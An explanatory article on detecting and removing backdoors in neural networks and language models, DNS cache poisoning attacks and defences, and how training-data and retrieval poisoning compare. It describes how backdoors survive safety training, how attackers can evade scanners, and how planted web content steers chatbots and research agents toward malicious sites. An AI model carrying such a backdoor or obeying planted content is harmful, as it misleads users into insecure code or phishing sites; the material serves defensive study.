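minimise over all patches: average loss on patched pictures, measured against the class + λ × size of the patch

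The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. Making a clean model label every picture "dog" takes a large patch, but if the model has a backdoor for "dog", a patch about the size of the trigger is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the patches found for all the classes and reports a backdoor if one is unusually small.

The largest tests of this approach come from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The organisers ran each team's detectors on models the team had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call trigger search arguably the programme's most successful approach. They score detectors by the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guesswork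 and 1 for a perfect detector. In 16 of the 17 rounds with listed trigger-search results, the best score was between 0.86 and 1. In the other round, which concerned network traffic, it was 0.71.

The search can be slow. Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took an average of 50 hours on an object detector, a model that finds and labels several objects in one picture, while the programme's time limit was ten minutes. A newer method that narrows the search as it goes took a few hundred seconds.

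Trigger search relies on the trigger being small and always the same, and it can miss a backdoor with several triggers. One of the programme's teams showed that an attacker can also hinder the search by training the model so that its output changes more abruptly near the trigger, which leaves less of a slope to follow.

Scanners can also raise false alarms, because clean models learn shortcuts too. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence for a cow and against a cat, and a patch of grass might then work like a trigger. Reese and colleagues report that some patches caused the chosen error more than half the time in clean object detectors. A scanner can't easily distinguish these accidental triggers from planted ones, although a developer would probably want to know about both.

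Some teams instead looked for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, without running the model. This is much faster, and it worked well on small models when the team had similar clean and backdoored models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to detect.

### Scanning language models

Searching directly for a trigger is infeasible for most language models. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers, and a language model has no short list of classes to check one by one.

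BAIT, a scanner from the TrojAI programme, looks for the attacker's output instead. Suppose a backdoor makes a model write a certain advertising slogan. The poisoned training data makes the model more likely to follow each word of the slogan with the next, to some extent even without the trigger. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary in turn to a set of ordinary prompts and checks how the model continues. If a token leads to the same high-probability continuation whatever the prompt, that continuation may be the attacker's slogan.

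BAIT's developers tested it on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Its average score on the 0.5-to-1 scale was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods they had adapted. It also got a perfect score in TrojAI's language-model round. But the same report describes large language models as an unsolved security challenge, partly because a trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. BAIT also works only if the planted output is fixed text. The model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) has no fixed output to find, because its backdoor makes it agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests.

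Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that tries to recover the trigger. It relies on a side effect of poisoning, which is that models tend to memorise the poison examples:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce poison examples at this point, trigger included.
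2. It searches these texts for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts pieces of the strings in front of ordinary questions and ranks them by three signs of a trigger. The network's processing of the question draws little on the string, the output becomes more predictable, and it differs from the model's usual answer.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

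The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In the cases it missed, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked the trigger too low.

The scanner doesn't always need to find the exact trigger, because other text can also activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger activated it about half the time. One reconstructed trigger for insecure code looked nothing like the real one but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

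The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of making no mistakes on 13. In a large public collection where few models have backdoors, most of the models that a scanner flags could be clean, as with documents from the web.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested BAIT and another scanner, ICLScan, on their own backdoored models. ICLScan checks how readily a model learns a new backdoor from examples in the prompt, because a model that already has one learns another more readily. To use it, the tester has to know what kind of behaviour to look for.

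| Model | Number with backdoors | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both older scanners did worse than their developers had claimed. But the comparison comes from the developers of a rival scanner, and BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

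Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that a practical scanner can't assume anything about the trigger or the planted behaviour. The scanner it presents doesn't quite meet that standard, because its last step used a different test for each behaviour. One test checked for repeated sentences, and the other used a program that looks for security flaws to detect insecure code. To detect a backdoor that subtly changed medical advice, someone would have to anticipate that behaviour and add a third test.

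A more serious limitation is that all the backdoors came from fine-tuning on small datasets, which the models had learned well. It is unclear whether a model would also reproduce 250 poison documents that each appeared once among billions of others in its pretraining data.

The method also depends on the trigger being a string the model can repeat. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption, though not the whole scanner, on a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was about Harry Potter, and it was too calm to activate the backdoor. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions one that activates when somebody fine-tunes the model.

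Backdoors are even harder to find for scanners that see only a model's text and not its parameters. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that one such scanner, which repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as input, missed every backdoor in one of six types of model and raised two false alarms. It caught 19% of the individual prompts it should have caught. According to the study, attackers can also get past BAIT if they prepare for it. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that attackers could get past their scanner too, by training the model to ignore everything except the exact trigger.

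### Looking at internal activations

A trigger changes a language model's *activations*, the values inside the network, in a recognisable way. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined this in models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split activations into separate features, and found features that almost perfectly distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it.

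But switching off those features did not always stop the backdoor. Some features detected the trigger, others carried the signal through the network, and others kept the model writing in the new language. Switching off some of the features that carried the signal did suppress the behaviour, and switching on certain others made the model change language without the trigger.

The researchers found such features by comparing prompts with and without a trigger they already knew. A developer who suspects an unknown backdoor has no such prompts, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect developers to have them. The technique is therefore more useful for studying or blocking a known backdoor than for finding a new one.

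### Removing a backdoor

*Pruning* means deleting parts of a network. Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign detector that were active only when the trigger was present, which suggests that a developer could remove a backdoor by running clean data through the model and deleting the neurons that contribute little. Pruning fails when the backdoor and the model's normal behavior depend on the same neurons, because the developer can't remove one without damaging the other.

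In a TrojAI test on traffic-sign classifiers, the attack still worked 24% of the time after pruning. Pruning also reduced accuracy on clean pictures to 71% in backdoored models and 51% in models that had never had a backdoor. When a second network corrected the classifier's activations instead, the attack worked 7% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures was 96% in backdoored models and 98% in the others. Training this network required 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored, and assembling such a collection for large language models would be extremely expensive.

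Researchers have also tried pruning on language models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) proposes one method and reports that words other than the planted trigger could also activate the backdoors. So a developer who has found a trigger can't make the model safe just by blocking that word in users' prompts.

Further training on clean data is the easiest method, since developers do it anyway. The experiments on pretraining showed that it weakens some backdoors slowly and leaves others almost unchanged. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which some backdoors deliberately trained into language models survived standard safety training.

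Training works far better once the developer knows the trigger and can pair it with correct answers. One TrojAI team retrained language-processing models smaller than today's chatbots, using triggers that its search had reconstructed, and the attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 5.8%. This kind of retraining is only as reliable as the search for the trigger.

*Unlearning* trains a model to stop a particular behaviour, for example with gradient steps that raise the loss on it instead of lowering it. The developer has to know what the model should forget, and pushing too hard damages related abilities. Several newer methods try to avoid the first problem:

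- *BackFlush* (2026) uses the same observation as ICLScan, that new backdoors are easier to plant in a model that already has one. One version reduced attack success rates in language models from 95–99% to 1–4%, but left the models noticeably worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 10 to 14. Another reduced them to below 1% with a perplexity of about 6.
- *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a harmless backdoor and removing the unknown one through the internal mechanisms that the two share.
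- In *latent adversarial training*, the developer disturbs the model's activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites research in which a targeted version improved removal without knowledge of the trigger.

Researchers can measure such success rates only because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger. A developer treating a suspicious model has no equivalent test, and a low success rate for one trigger doesn't rule out a second backdoor. Reese and colleagues regard removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved scientific problem.

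The most dependable remedy is to go back to a copy of the model from before the poison arrived and train again without it. If a contractor poisoned a fine-tuning set, this may take only hours, because the pretrained model is still clean. It is much harder if the poison came from the web, because poisoned documents scattered through a pretraining corpus may affect the model from the first day of training. If they do, no clean copy exists, and starting again can cost as much as training the original model. The developer also has to find the poison first, or the new model will learn it too. Retraining is easier for a system that trains many models on separate parts of the data, because removing one poisoned example requires retraining only one of them.

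Hu and colleagues suggest a fallback for agents that works even if the backdoor remains. Whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually run the attacker's command, so its operator can run it in an isolated environment, give it few permissions and require a person to approve risky commands. These controls can stop an agent from downloading and running a hostile program. They offer little protection against a model that gives biased advice or writes subtly flawed code, because neither involves a command that looks dangerous.

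## How does DNS cache poisoning work?

To put a false address in the cache of a lookup server, or *resolver*, an attacker has to send the server a convincing reply before the real one arrives. Until 2008, an attacker often had to guess only a number between 0 and 65,535, but had few chances to guess it. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky then found a way to get unlimited chances. Software makers responded by adding a second number to guess, but researchers have since found several ways around it.

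### An ordinary lookup

Suppose a user types www.example.org into a browser.

1. The user's device sends the name to a resolver, usually one that the internet provider runs.
2. The resolver checks its cache. If it has an answer that has not expired, it returns that answer and the lookup ends here.
3. Otherwise it sends a query to one of the root servers at the top of the domain name system. The root server replies with a *referral* to the servers for .org, and one of those replies with a referral to the authoritative name server for example.org.
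4. The authoritative name server returns the address of www.example.org with a time to live, for example 3,600 seconds.
5. The resolver passes the address to the user's device and keeps a copy for an hour. During that hour, everyone else who looks up the name through this resolver gets the copy.

Most DNS queries and replies travel as single packets over UDP, a protocol that doesn't set up a connection first. The sender fills in the source address on each packet, like the return address on an envelope. *From IP to Transport and Beyond* (Dai, Jeitner and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 30% of networks don't stop their users from filling in a false one.

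### Racing the real answer

The attacker first gets the resolver to look up a name. A customer of the internet provider that runs the resolver can do this easily, and other attackers can lure a user to a web page that contains an image from the target domain. The attacker then sends the resolver false replies that appear to come from the authoritative name server.

Hubert and van Mook (2009), in *Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers*, an internet standard also known as RFC 5452, list what a reply needs for a resolver to accept it:

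- It repeats the question that the resolver asked.
- It carries the same transaction number, a 16-bit number that the resolver chooses for each query.
- It comes from the address to which the resolver sent the query.
- It arrives at the address and *port* from which the resolver sent the query. A port is a number that tells a computer which program a packet is for.

The attacker knows the question in the DNS query and can find out the addresses of the resolver and the name server. In 2008, many resolvers used the same port for every query, which left only the transaction number to guess. It has 65,536 possible values, so guessing it takes 32,768 tries on average.

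The resolver accepts the first reply that meets all the conditions, and the real one usually arrives within about a tenth of a second. If the attacker hasn't guessed correctly by then, the resolver caches the real answer and sends no new query for that name until the time to live runs out. Hubert and van Mook calculate that an attacker who sends 7,000 false replies a second against a name with a time to live of one hour has a 10% chance of success in the first day and a 50% chance after a week.

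### Kaminsky's attack

Kaminsky's attack removes the wait between attempts. The attacker looks up a name that doesn't exist, such as 1.example.org. The resolver can't have an answer in its cache, so it has to send a query. If the attempt fails, the attacker immediately tries again with 2.example.org, and so on.

A false address for 1.example.org would be of little use, because nobody visits it. Gilad, Herzberg and Shulman (2013) explain in *Off-Path Hacking* that the attacker's false reply is therefore a referral. It names the real name server for example.org but gives the attacker's address for it. The resolver accepts this address because it concerns the domain the resolver was asking about. From then on, the resolver sends the attacker its queries for every name in example.org, including those of the website and the mail server.

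Suppose the attacker manages to send 200 false replies, each with a different transaction number, before the real answer arrives. The chance of success in one attempt is

p = 200 / 65,536 ≈ 0.3%

and the chance of at least one success in A attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^A

This reaches 50% after about 227 attempts. At a tenth of a second each, they take less than half a minute.

US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, warned in 2008 that existing tools could reliably poison any domain an attacker chose on most resolvers. According to a timeline by DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators and researchers, experts had met at Microsoft that March to discuss a solution. Almost all DNS software makers released updates together on 8 July. They had hoped to keep the details secret until August, but the details leaked within two weeks.

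The updates applied an existing idea by making resolvers choose a random port for each query. Daniel Bernstein had warned in 2002 that a random transaction number was not enough on its own, and ISC, which develops the widely used resolver software BIND, listed his program djbdns among the few that were not vulnerable (ISC, 2008).

A random port adds up to 16 bits, so the chance of success with 200 false replies becomes

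p = 200 / (65,536 × 65,536) ≈ 1 in 21 million

The attacker now needs about 15 million attempts for a 50% chance, which would take 17 days at a tenth of a second each. (The real figure is slightly lower, because a resolver can use only about 64,000 of the ports.)

An attacker with more bandwidth needs less time. Hubert and van Mook estimate that 7,000 false replies a second give a 50% chance of success within 7 seconds if the port is known and within 116 hours if it is random. These times fit their formula only if the attacker knows which of the domain's name servers the resolver will query. By the same calculation, an attacker who sends 700,000 replies a second would need just over an hour against a random port, but an operator would probably notice the traffic, which would be about 450 megabits per second. CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning*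 (2008) describes random ports as making attacks impractical rather than impossible.

### Why the problem came back

The random port protects a resolver only if the attacker has to guess it. *DNS-CPM* (Afek, Berger and Bremler-Barr, 2025) lists 18 significant cache poisoning attacks published between 1993 and 2024, 14 of them after Kaminsky's. The table below sorts the attacks by the main weakness they exploited, except for the 1993 attack, which took place inside the resolver.

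| Weakness | Year of publication | False packets needed |
|---|---|---|
| The port is fixed or already known | 2002, 2008 | 65,536 in 2002, 200 per query in 2008 |
| Random numbers are predictable, or a router's settings are | 2007, 2021, 2022 (two attacks) | From just over 100 to 65,536 |
| A side channel reveals the port | 2012, 2013, 2020, 2024 | 65,536 |
| The reply arrives in fragments | 2012, 2013 (two attacks), 2020, 2021, 2023 | From 1 to 65,536 |
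| The resolver accepts records from outside the domain | 2023 | 65,536 |

A *side channel* is behaviour that unintentionally gives away information. For example, the devices in a home or office often share one internet address through a router, which assigns a port to each outgoing query. If the router assigns ports in sequence, one port can reveal the next, even if the resolver chose its own port at random. Other attacks exploited a limit that operating systems placed on error messages about closed ports. By checking whether the limit had been reached, an attacker could work out which port was open. An attacker who knows the port only has to guess the transaction number, and can send all 65,536 possibilities in under a second.

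Such attacks often need favourable conditions. Dai and colleagues found that the attack based on error messages could work against only the roughly 18% of domains whose name servers limit how many queries they answer. The attacker uses this limit to delay the real answer. The resolver's operating system must also lack the fix.

*Fragmentation* lets an attacker poison the cache without guessing the port or the transaction number. If a reply is too large for one packet, the network splits it, and only the first fragment contains those two numbers. The attacker supplies a false second fragment, which the resolver joins to the real first one. The two fragments must share an identification number, but under the older internet protocol, IPv4, this number has only 16 bits and is sometimes predictable. When it is predictable, a single false packet can be enough. The newer IPv6 uses 32 bits, and DNS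 operators now try to keep replies small enough to fit in one packet.

Predictable random numbers can make the attack equally easy. Hubert and van Mook point out that an attacker can get a resolver to send queries to the attacker's own server, and so see some of the numbers the resolver chooses. If the random number generator is weak, the attacker can use them to predict the next ones.

A server that answers for example.net has no authority over bank.com, so a resolver should ignore anything that server adds about bank.com. The 2023 attack, in the last row of the table, worked because some resolvers that forward queries to other servers failed to apply this rule. A false reply about the attacker's own domain could then give the attacker control over a whole top-level domain, such as .com, for everyone who used the resolver.

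Some attackers avoid guessing by tricking other networks into sending them traffic meant for a name server. They can then read the query and reply with the right numbers. Dai and colleagues report that most known real-world attempts at cache poisoning involved either these *route hijacks* or break-ins at a name server or the company that registered the domain. The guessing attacks are mostly the work of researchers, although an attack that lasted only as long as a cache entry might leave few traces.

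Two other attacks have similar names. In ARP poisoning, an attacker on a local network sends false information about which device has which internet address, so that other people's traffic goes to the attacker's device. In web cache poisoning, an attacker gets a cache of web pages to store a harmful page and serve it to later visitors.

### Vulnerabilities disclosed since October 2025

On 22 October 2025, ISC disclosed two flaws in BIND that repeated old mistakes. ISC's *Cache poisoning attacks with unsolicited RRs* (2025) describes how BIND sometimes accepted records from a reply that it should have rejected, which let an attacker add false ones to the cache. ISC's *Cache poisoning due to weak PRNG* (2025) describes a weak random number generator that in some circumstances let an attacker predict both the port and the transaction number. Amit Klein, one of the two researchers who reported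 the second flaw, had found predictable transaction numbers in BIND in 2007.

ISC rated both flaws 8.6 out of 10 for severity and, when it published the advisories, knew of no attacks that used them. Operators could fix them only by installing a new version of BIND. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40778* rates the first flaw as important but not critical, because a poisoned cache doesn't let the attacker run programs on the resolver. Early counts of vulnerable servers were too high. Censys' *October 24 Advisory* (2025) at first included every server with an affected version of BIND, although the flaw affects only resolvers.

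A different kind of attack starts on the victim's own device. Phones and computers have a *stub resolver*, a small program that sends lookups to the full resolver and often keeps a cache. In *Cross User/App Network Attacks*, Shahar and Klein (2026) poisoned this cache on Linux, Android and Windows using a malicious app with no special permissions. The app can't read other programs' traffic, but it can detect which ports are in use. For example, if it tries to claim a port and the system refuses, another program probably has it. The app reports the port to a remote accomplice, who then has to guess only the transaction number.

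The difficulty of the attack depends on the operating system. On Linux, the attacker can delay the real answer long enough to try every transaction number. On Android, the app has to find the port and the accomplice has to guess the transaction number before the real answer arrives, typically within 50 to 100 milliseconds, so the attack may need many attempts. On Windows, the attacker gets only one guess per attempt, because a wrong guess stops Windows from caching any later answer to the same query. The attacker needs about 45,000 attempts for a 50% chance of success, but at ten milliseconds each, they would take less than eight minutes.

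Shahar and Klein did not test every part of the attack under real conditions. Their cloud provider blocked packets with false source addresses, so they rewrote the addresses inside their own network. The attack also poisons only one device and does most harm to apps that don't encrypt their connections. In one study they cite, about 8% of 35,000 Android apps sent some unencrypted web traffic. Their report led to several patches.

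### Randomness and TCP

Hubert and van Mook require resolvers to choose both the port and the transaction number unpredictably, from as wide a range as possible. Some resolvers also mix capital and small letters at random in the query, as in eXaMPle.oRg, and check that the reply uses the same capitalization. Each letter doubles the number of possibilities, so the ten letters of example.org multiply it by 1,024, but a short name gains much less.

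A resolver can also switch to TCP, which sets up a connection before sending any data. The two computers exchange 32-bit sequence numbers, which an attacker who can't see the traffic would have to guess. Hubert and van Mook suggest that a resolver switch when it receives many replies that don't match. The stub resolver on Apple devices uses TCP for about ten seconds after a single wrong reply, which defeated Shahar and Klein's attack.

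Afek and colleagues propose a separate filter to make resolvers switch to TCP. After five suspicious replies, it empties the next ones and marks them as incomplete, which normally makes a resolver repeat the query that way. Even if the attacker knows the port, five guesses have a 5/65,536 chance of succeeding, or 0.0076%. However, repeated attacks would raise that probability. In one measurement, 2.67% of resolvers also did not switch to TCP when they should have.

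Encrypted DNS, such as DNS over HTTPS, protects the connection between the user and the resolver but doesn't stop the resolver from storing a false answer. Encrypted websites limit the damage, because a browser warns the user if a site can't present a valid certificate. But Hubert and van Mook note that some issuers grant a certificate to anyone who can answer an email sent to the domain. An attacker who poisons the issuer's resolver could receive that email and use it to get a certificate.

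### DNSSEC

All these measures make it harder to get a false reply accepted, but the resolver still can't tell who wrote a reply. ISC's advisory on Kaminsky's attack, *CVE-2008-1447* (2008), therefore called DNSSEC "the only full solution".

With DNSSEC, the owner of example.org signs the domain's records with a secret key. The .org servers publish a signed fingerprint of the matching public key, and the root servers do the same for .org. A resolver that knows the root's public key can check each signature in turn. If a required signature is missing or wrong, the resolver returns an error instead of the answer. Kaminsky's false referral might still lead the resolver to the attacker's server, but that server can't sign a false address for www.example.org, so the attacker could block access to the site but not replace it.

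A DNSSEC signature shows only that the records came unchanged from someone with the key, not that the owner is honest or the website is safe. It also doesn't help if an attacker takes over the owner's account with the domain registrar, because the attacker can then publish a new key. DNSSEC doesn't encrypt the records, so anyone who can see the traffic can read them.

Even a signed answer is usually protected only until it reaches the resolver. CircleID (2023) reports that very few users' devices check signatures, so most rely on the resolver to check them. This is why DNSSEC didn't protect the stub resolvers that Shahar and Klein attacked.

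DNSSEC also needs maintenance, and mistakes can make a domain unreachable. The root key needs replacing from time to time and has been replaced once, in October 2018. According to APNIC (2026), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, the plan in May 2026 was to replace it again that October. A resolver that checks signatures but doesn't have the new key would return errors to its users.

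DNSSEC adoption has been slow. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), a post on APNIC's blog, puts the validation rate at 36% in 2025 and the rate of secure delegation, which links a domain's key to the level above, at 7%. The validation rate is a share of users. APNIC's *How we measure* (2023) explains that the registry tests how many people can't open a name with a deliberately invalid signature. SIDN's *Half of all Dutch internet users now have DNSSEC-validating resolvers* lists national rates from 19% in Austria to 75% in Luxembourg.

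DNSSEC stops a false answer only if the domain is signed and the user's resolver checks the signature. If these conditions were independent, both would hold for about 2.5% of random pairings of a user and a domain (0.36 × 0.07). The share of actual lookups protected may be higher, because popular sites are more likely to use DNSSEC. Whisper Security found signatures on 4.7% of 209 million domains under generic endings such as .com, but on 12.6% of those among the million most popular sites.

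## How does data poisoning differ from DNS cache poisoning?

In both attacks, a system accepts and stores malicious data that later affects people who had no contact with the attacker. The main difference is that a DNS resolver stores each address as a separate record and returns it unchanged, whereas training blends huge numbers of examples into the same parameters. An operator can therefore delete a false address in seconds, but the developer of a poisoned model may have to retrain it.

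The table compares a poisoned resolver with a neural network trained on poisoned data. The comparison is inferred from research on each attack, because none of the studies cited here makes the whole comparison.

| | DNS cache poisoning | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the attack corrupts | A separate record | Parameters that the model also uses for other tasks |
| Is there a correct answer to check against? | Yes, the one the domain's owner has published | Usually not |
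| How the attacker gets in | By impersonating an authoritative name server | By contributing data like anyone else |
| How certain the effect is | Certain once the resolver accepts the record | A matter of probability at every stage |
| Who is affected | Users of that resolver who look up that name | Users of the model, anywhere, whose input concerns the subject or contains the trigger |
| How long it lasts | Until the record expires or an operator deletes it | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model, and sometimes longer |
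| How to detect it | Ask the authoritative name server again and compare | Search the data, test the model or scan it for backdoors, with no guarantee |
| How to repair it | Delete the record and fix the weakness | Find the poison, remove it and retrain |

A false DNS record affects only the names it covers. A successful Kaminsky attack can affect a whole domain, but the resolver's other records stay correct. Some learning systems are almost as easy to repair as a DNS cache. SpamBayes only counts words, so an operator who finds a poison email can subtract it from the counts and get exactly the filter that would have existed without it. An operator can't subtract a training example from a neural network this way, because each gradient step depends on all the steps before it.

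A DNS answer is correct if it matches what the domain's owner has published. Most training data has no such authority. For example, nobody decides which review of a restaurant is correct. Some facts, such as a bank's web address, do have an authority, but the developer would still have to know which of billions of sentences to check.

A DNS cache poisoner usually has to impersonate someone else, whereas someone who poisons a web corpus can publish under their own name. Checking identities would not reveal that kind of poisoning. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker has little skill, little money and no inside knowledge, and that everyone who collects or distributes the data is honest.

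Once a resolver accepts a forged reply, it returns the false address every time, however many correct replies it received before. The attacker can often look up the name to see whether the attack worked, and try again if it didn't. Poisoned text has to get past filters, influence training and survive post-training, and even then the model may act on it only some of the time. Hu and colleagues' most successful backdoor worked on a single try only about half the time. A real attacker might also have to wait months for a model's release to find out whether the attack worked.

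A DNS attacker reaches the customers of a particular internet provider, for example, while someone who poisons a model selects people by what they ask about. An operator who notices a false DNS record can delete it at once, even if the attacker gave it a long time to live (TTL), but replacing a poisoned model may not remove the poison if the developer trains the new one on the same corpus.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), which compares web security with the security of language models, describes poison absorbed in training as persistent and difficult to detect with defences that run while the model is in use. This is partly because a developer can't look up how the model would have answered without the poison.

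### Sending a bank's customers to a false site

Suppose an attacker wants customers of a small bank at bank.example to enter their passwords on a copy of its website.

In DNS cache poisoning, the attacker poisons an internet provider's resolver so that bank.example leads to the attacker's server, which hosts a copy of the bank's site. A customer who types the correct address reaches the copy, and the address bar shows the bank's real name. The attacker normally has no valid certificate for that name, so the browser shows a warning. Unless the attacker has tricked an issuer into granting a certificate, the attack works only on people who ignore the warning and on apps that don't check certificates. Customers reach the real bank again once the provider deletes the false record and any cached copies of it on their own devices expire.

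In the chatbot version, the attacker registers a new name, such as bank-login.example, and puts the copy there. The attacker then publishes help articles and forum answers that call it the bank's login page, hoping that a developer will train the chatbot on them. If this works, a customer who asks the chatbot where to log in gets the false address. This time the browser gives no warning, because the attacker owns bank-login.example and can get a valid certificate for it. The DNS lookup is also correct. These checks confirm that customers have reached the site they asked for, but not that it belongs to their bank.

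Chatbots sometimes give wrong addresses without any attack. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the security company Netcraft describes asking models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* reported the test in July 2025. The models named 97 domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand and 5 to unrelated businesses. The other 28 were unregistered, parked or empty. An attacker could register some of these names and wait for the models to send customers there, which is much easier than poisoning a corpus.

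Netcraft found that regional banks and credit unions fared worse than global brands, and suggests that the models were trained on less text about them. For the same reason, an attacker might need less poison to give a model a false address for a small bank. Newer models may do better, particularly if they look up the address instead of relying on memory, but searches can also fail. When Netcraft asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the login page of the US bank Wells Fargo, the top link led to a fake page on a free Google service. Netcraft sells protection against such sites, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

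Some evidence suggests that false addresses also reach models through training. In November 2024, a man lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after running a program that ChatGPT had written for him. The program sent his account's secret key to a fraudulent web service. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fraudsters had spread documentation for this service across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust.

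To find out whether this was an isolated case, the researchers took lists of known scam sites and had language models write ordinary programming requests to match what each site claimed to offer. Four models given these requests produced programs, 4.24% of which contained a malicious address. The researchers then took 1,377 requests on which all four models had failed and tried them on seven models released in 2025, which produced malicious addresses in 12.9% to 47.3% of cases. These higher figures don't apply to ordinary programming, because the researchers had selected requests already known to cause the problem.

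The study excluded web search, so the addresses must have come from the models themselves. The scam pages were most likely in the training data, although the researchers couldn't inspect it. The fraudsters may have written their pages mainly to deceive human programmers. Netcraft believes the people behind the service in the ChatGPT case were aiming at AI tools, because they promoted it through GitHub accounts with carefully invented histories. It found at least five programmers who had copied the malicious code into their own projects. Such copies could end up in the training data of later models, even if the original pages disappear.

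A web address is easier to correct than most poisoned content because it can be checked after the model produces it. Chen, Saba and colleagues recommend comparing every address in generated code with lists of malicious sites. A chatbot's operator could similarly compare login addresses with a list of banks' real domains. The bank could also get the false site taken down, which would make the chatbot's answer useless rather than dangerous until somebody else registered the name. These measures protect customers without retraining, although the false address remains in the model.

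### Which DNS defences carry over?

DNSSEC works well against forged records because the owner of a domain is also the authority on its address, so the owner's signature shows both where a record came from and that it is correct. A signature or hash on training data can show that nobody has changed the content, but not that it is true or harmless. An attacker who poisons a corpus with web pages could put a valid signature on every page.

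DNS resolvers ignore what a server adds about other people's domains. A developer could similarly accept a bank's address only from the bank or its regulator. This would work for facts with a clear owner, such as telephone numbers and programs' official download pages, but it would help little with medicine or history, where no single source has the right to decide what is true.

Randomness can help defend against both attacks. Random ports make it harder to forge a DNS reply, and copying Wikipedia's articles in random order would make it harder to time a false edit. But timing matters only if the false content is likely to disappear soon, because someone who controls a website can leave a false page there for years and wait for a crawler.

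Expiry dates are harder to carry over from DNS records to machine-learning models. Looking up an address again takes a resolver almost no work, but a developer who wanted a model to expire would have to train a new one, possibly on the same false pages.

### Where the two attacks meet

An attacker could in principle use a forged DNS answer to poison training data. Suppose the attacker poisons the resolver that a web crawler uses, just before the crawler visits a well-known news site. The crawler would then collect the attacker's pages and store them under the news site's name. The false record might expire within an hour, but the pages would stay in the corpus.

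HTTPS, which encrypts web connections, limits this attack for the same reason it protects the bank's customers. The attacker's server has no certificate for the news site's name, so a crawler that checks certificates will refuse the connection. Crawlers that don't check them remain exposed, as do pages requested over an unencrypted connection. Carlini and colleagues did not study tampering with unencrypted traffic, but noted that it could only make their attacks more successful.

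The attack that Carlini and colleagues did study, buying expired domains, needs no forgery. The buyer becomes the domain's legitimate owner and can sign its DNS records and get a certificate for it. DNSSEC and HTTPS would both confirm that a developer had reached the right server, because neither checks whether the domain has changed hands since the dataset was compiled. A hash of the original image would reveal that the image had been replaced, because it identifies the content rather than the server. They note that criminals have long bought expired domains, including those of defunct banks, to exploit the trust that people and programs still place in them.

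### Planted documents in a search index

Some attacks on AI systems are closer to DNS cache poisoning than to data poisoning, because they leave the model unchanged and corrupt something it looks up. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program converts the user's question and each document in a collection into lists of numbers called *embeddings*, which represent their meaning. It then gives the model the question and the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. An attacker who can add a document to the collection may be able to change the model's answer.

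*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* classes this as data poisoning, but the false document remains a separate item that an operator can delete. It can take effect as soon as the program indexes it and may affect many users until somebody removes it. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) studies an attack much like the bank example, in which planted documents are meant to make a system recommend a malicious website.

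The attack is less certain than a false DNS record because the model still has to use the document. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which allows the attacker only one document per question, describes the two necessary conditions as retrieval of the document and adoption of its claim by the model. If the claim never appears without the document, then

chance of a false answer = chance of retrieval × chance that the model repeats the claim after retrieval

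The second of these chances was high in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), the Cornell study of 13 planted words mentioned earlier. The agents in that study search the live web, instead of a fixed collection of documents, and write reports. The attacker promotes something by adding a short text to a page that such agents often find, such as a Reddit discussion about restaurants in a certain city.

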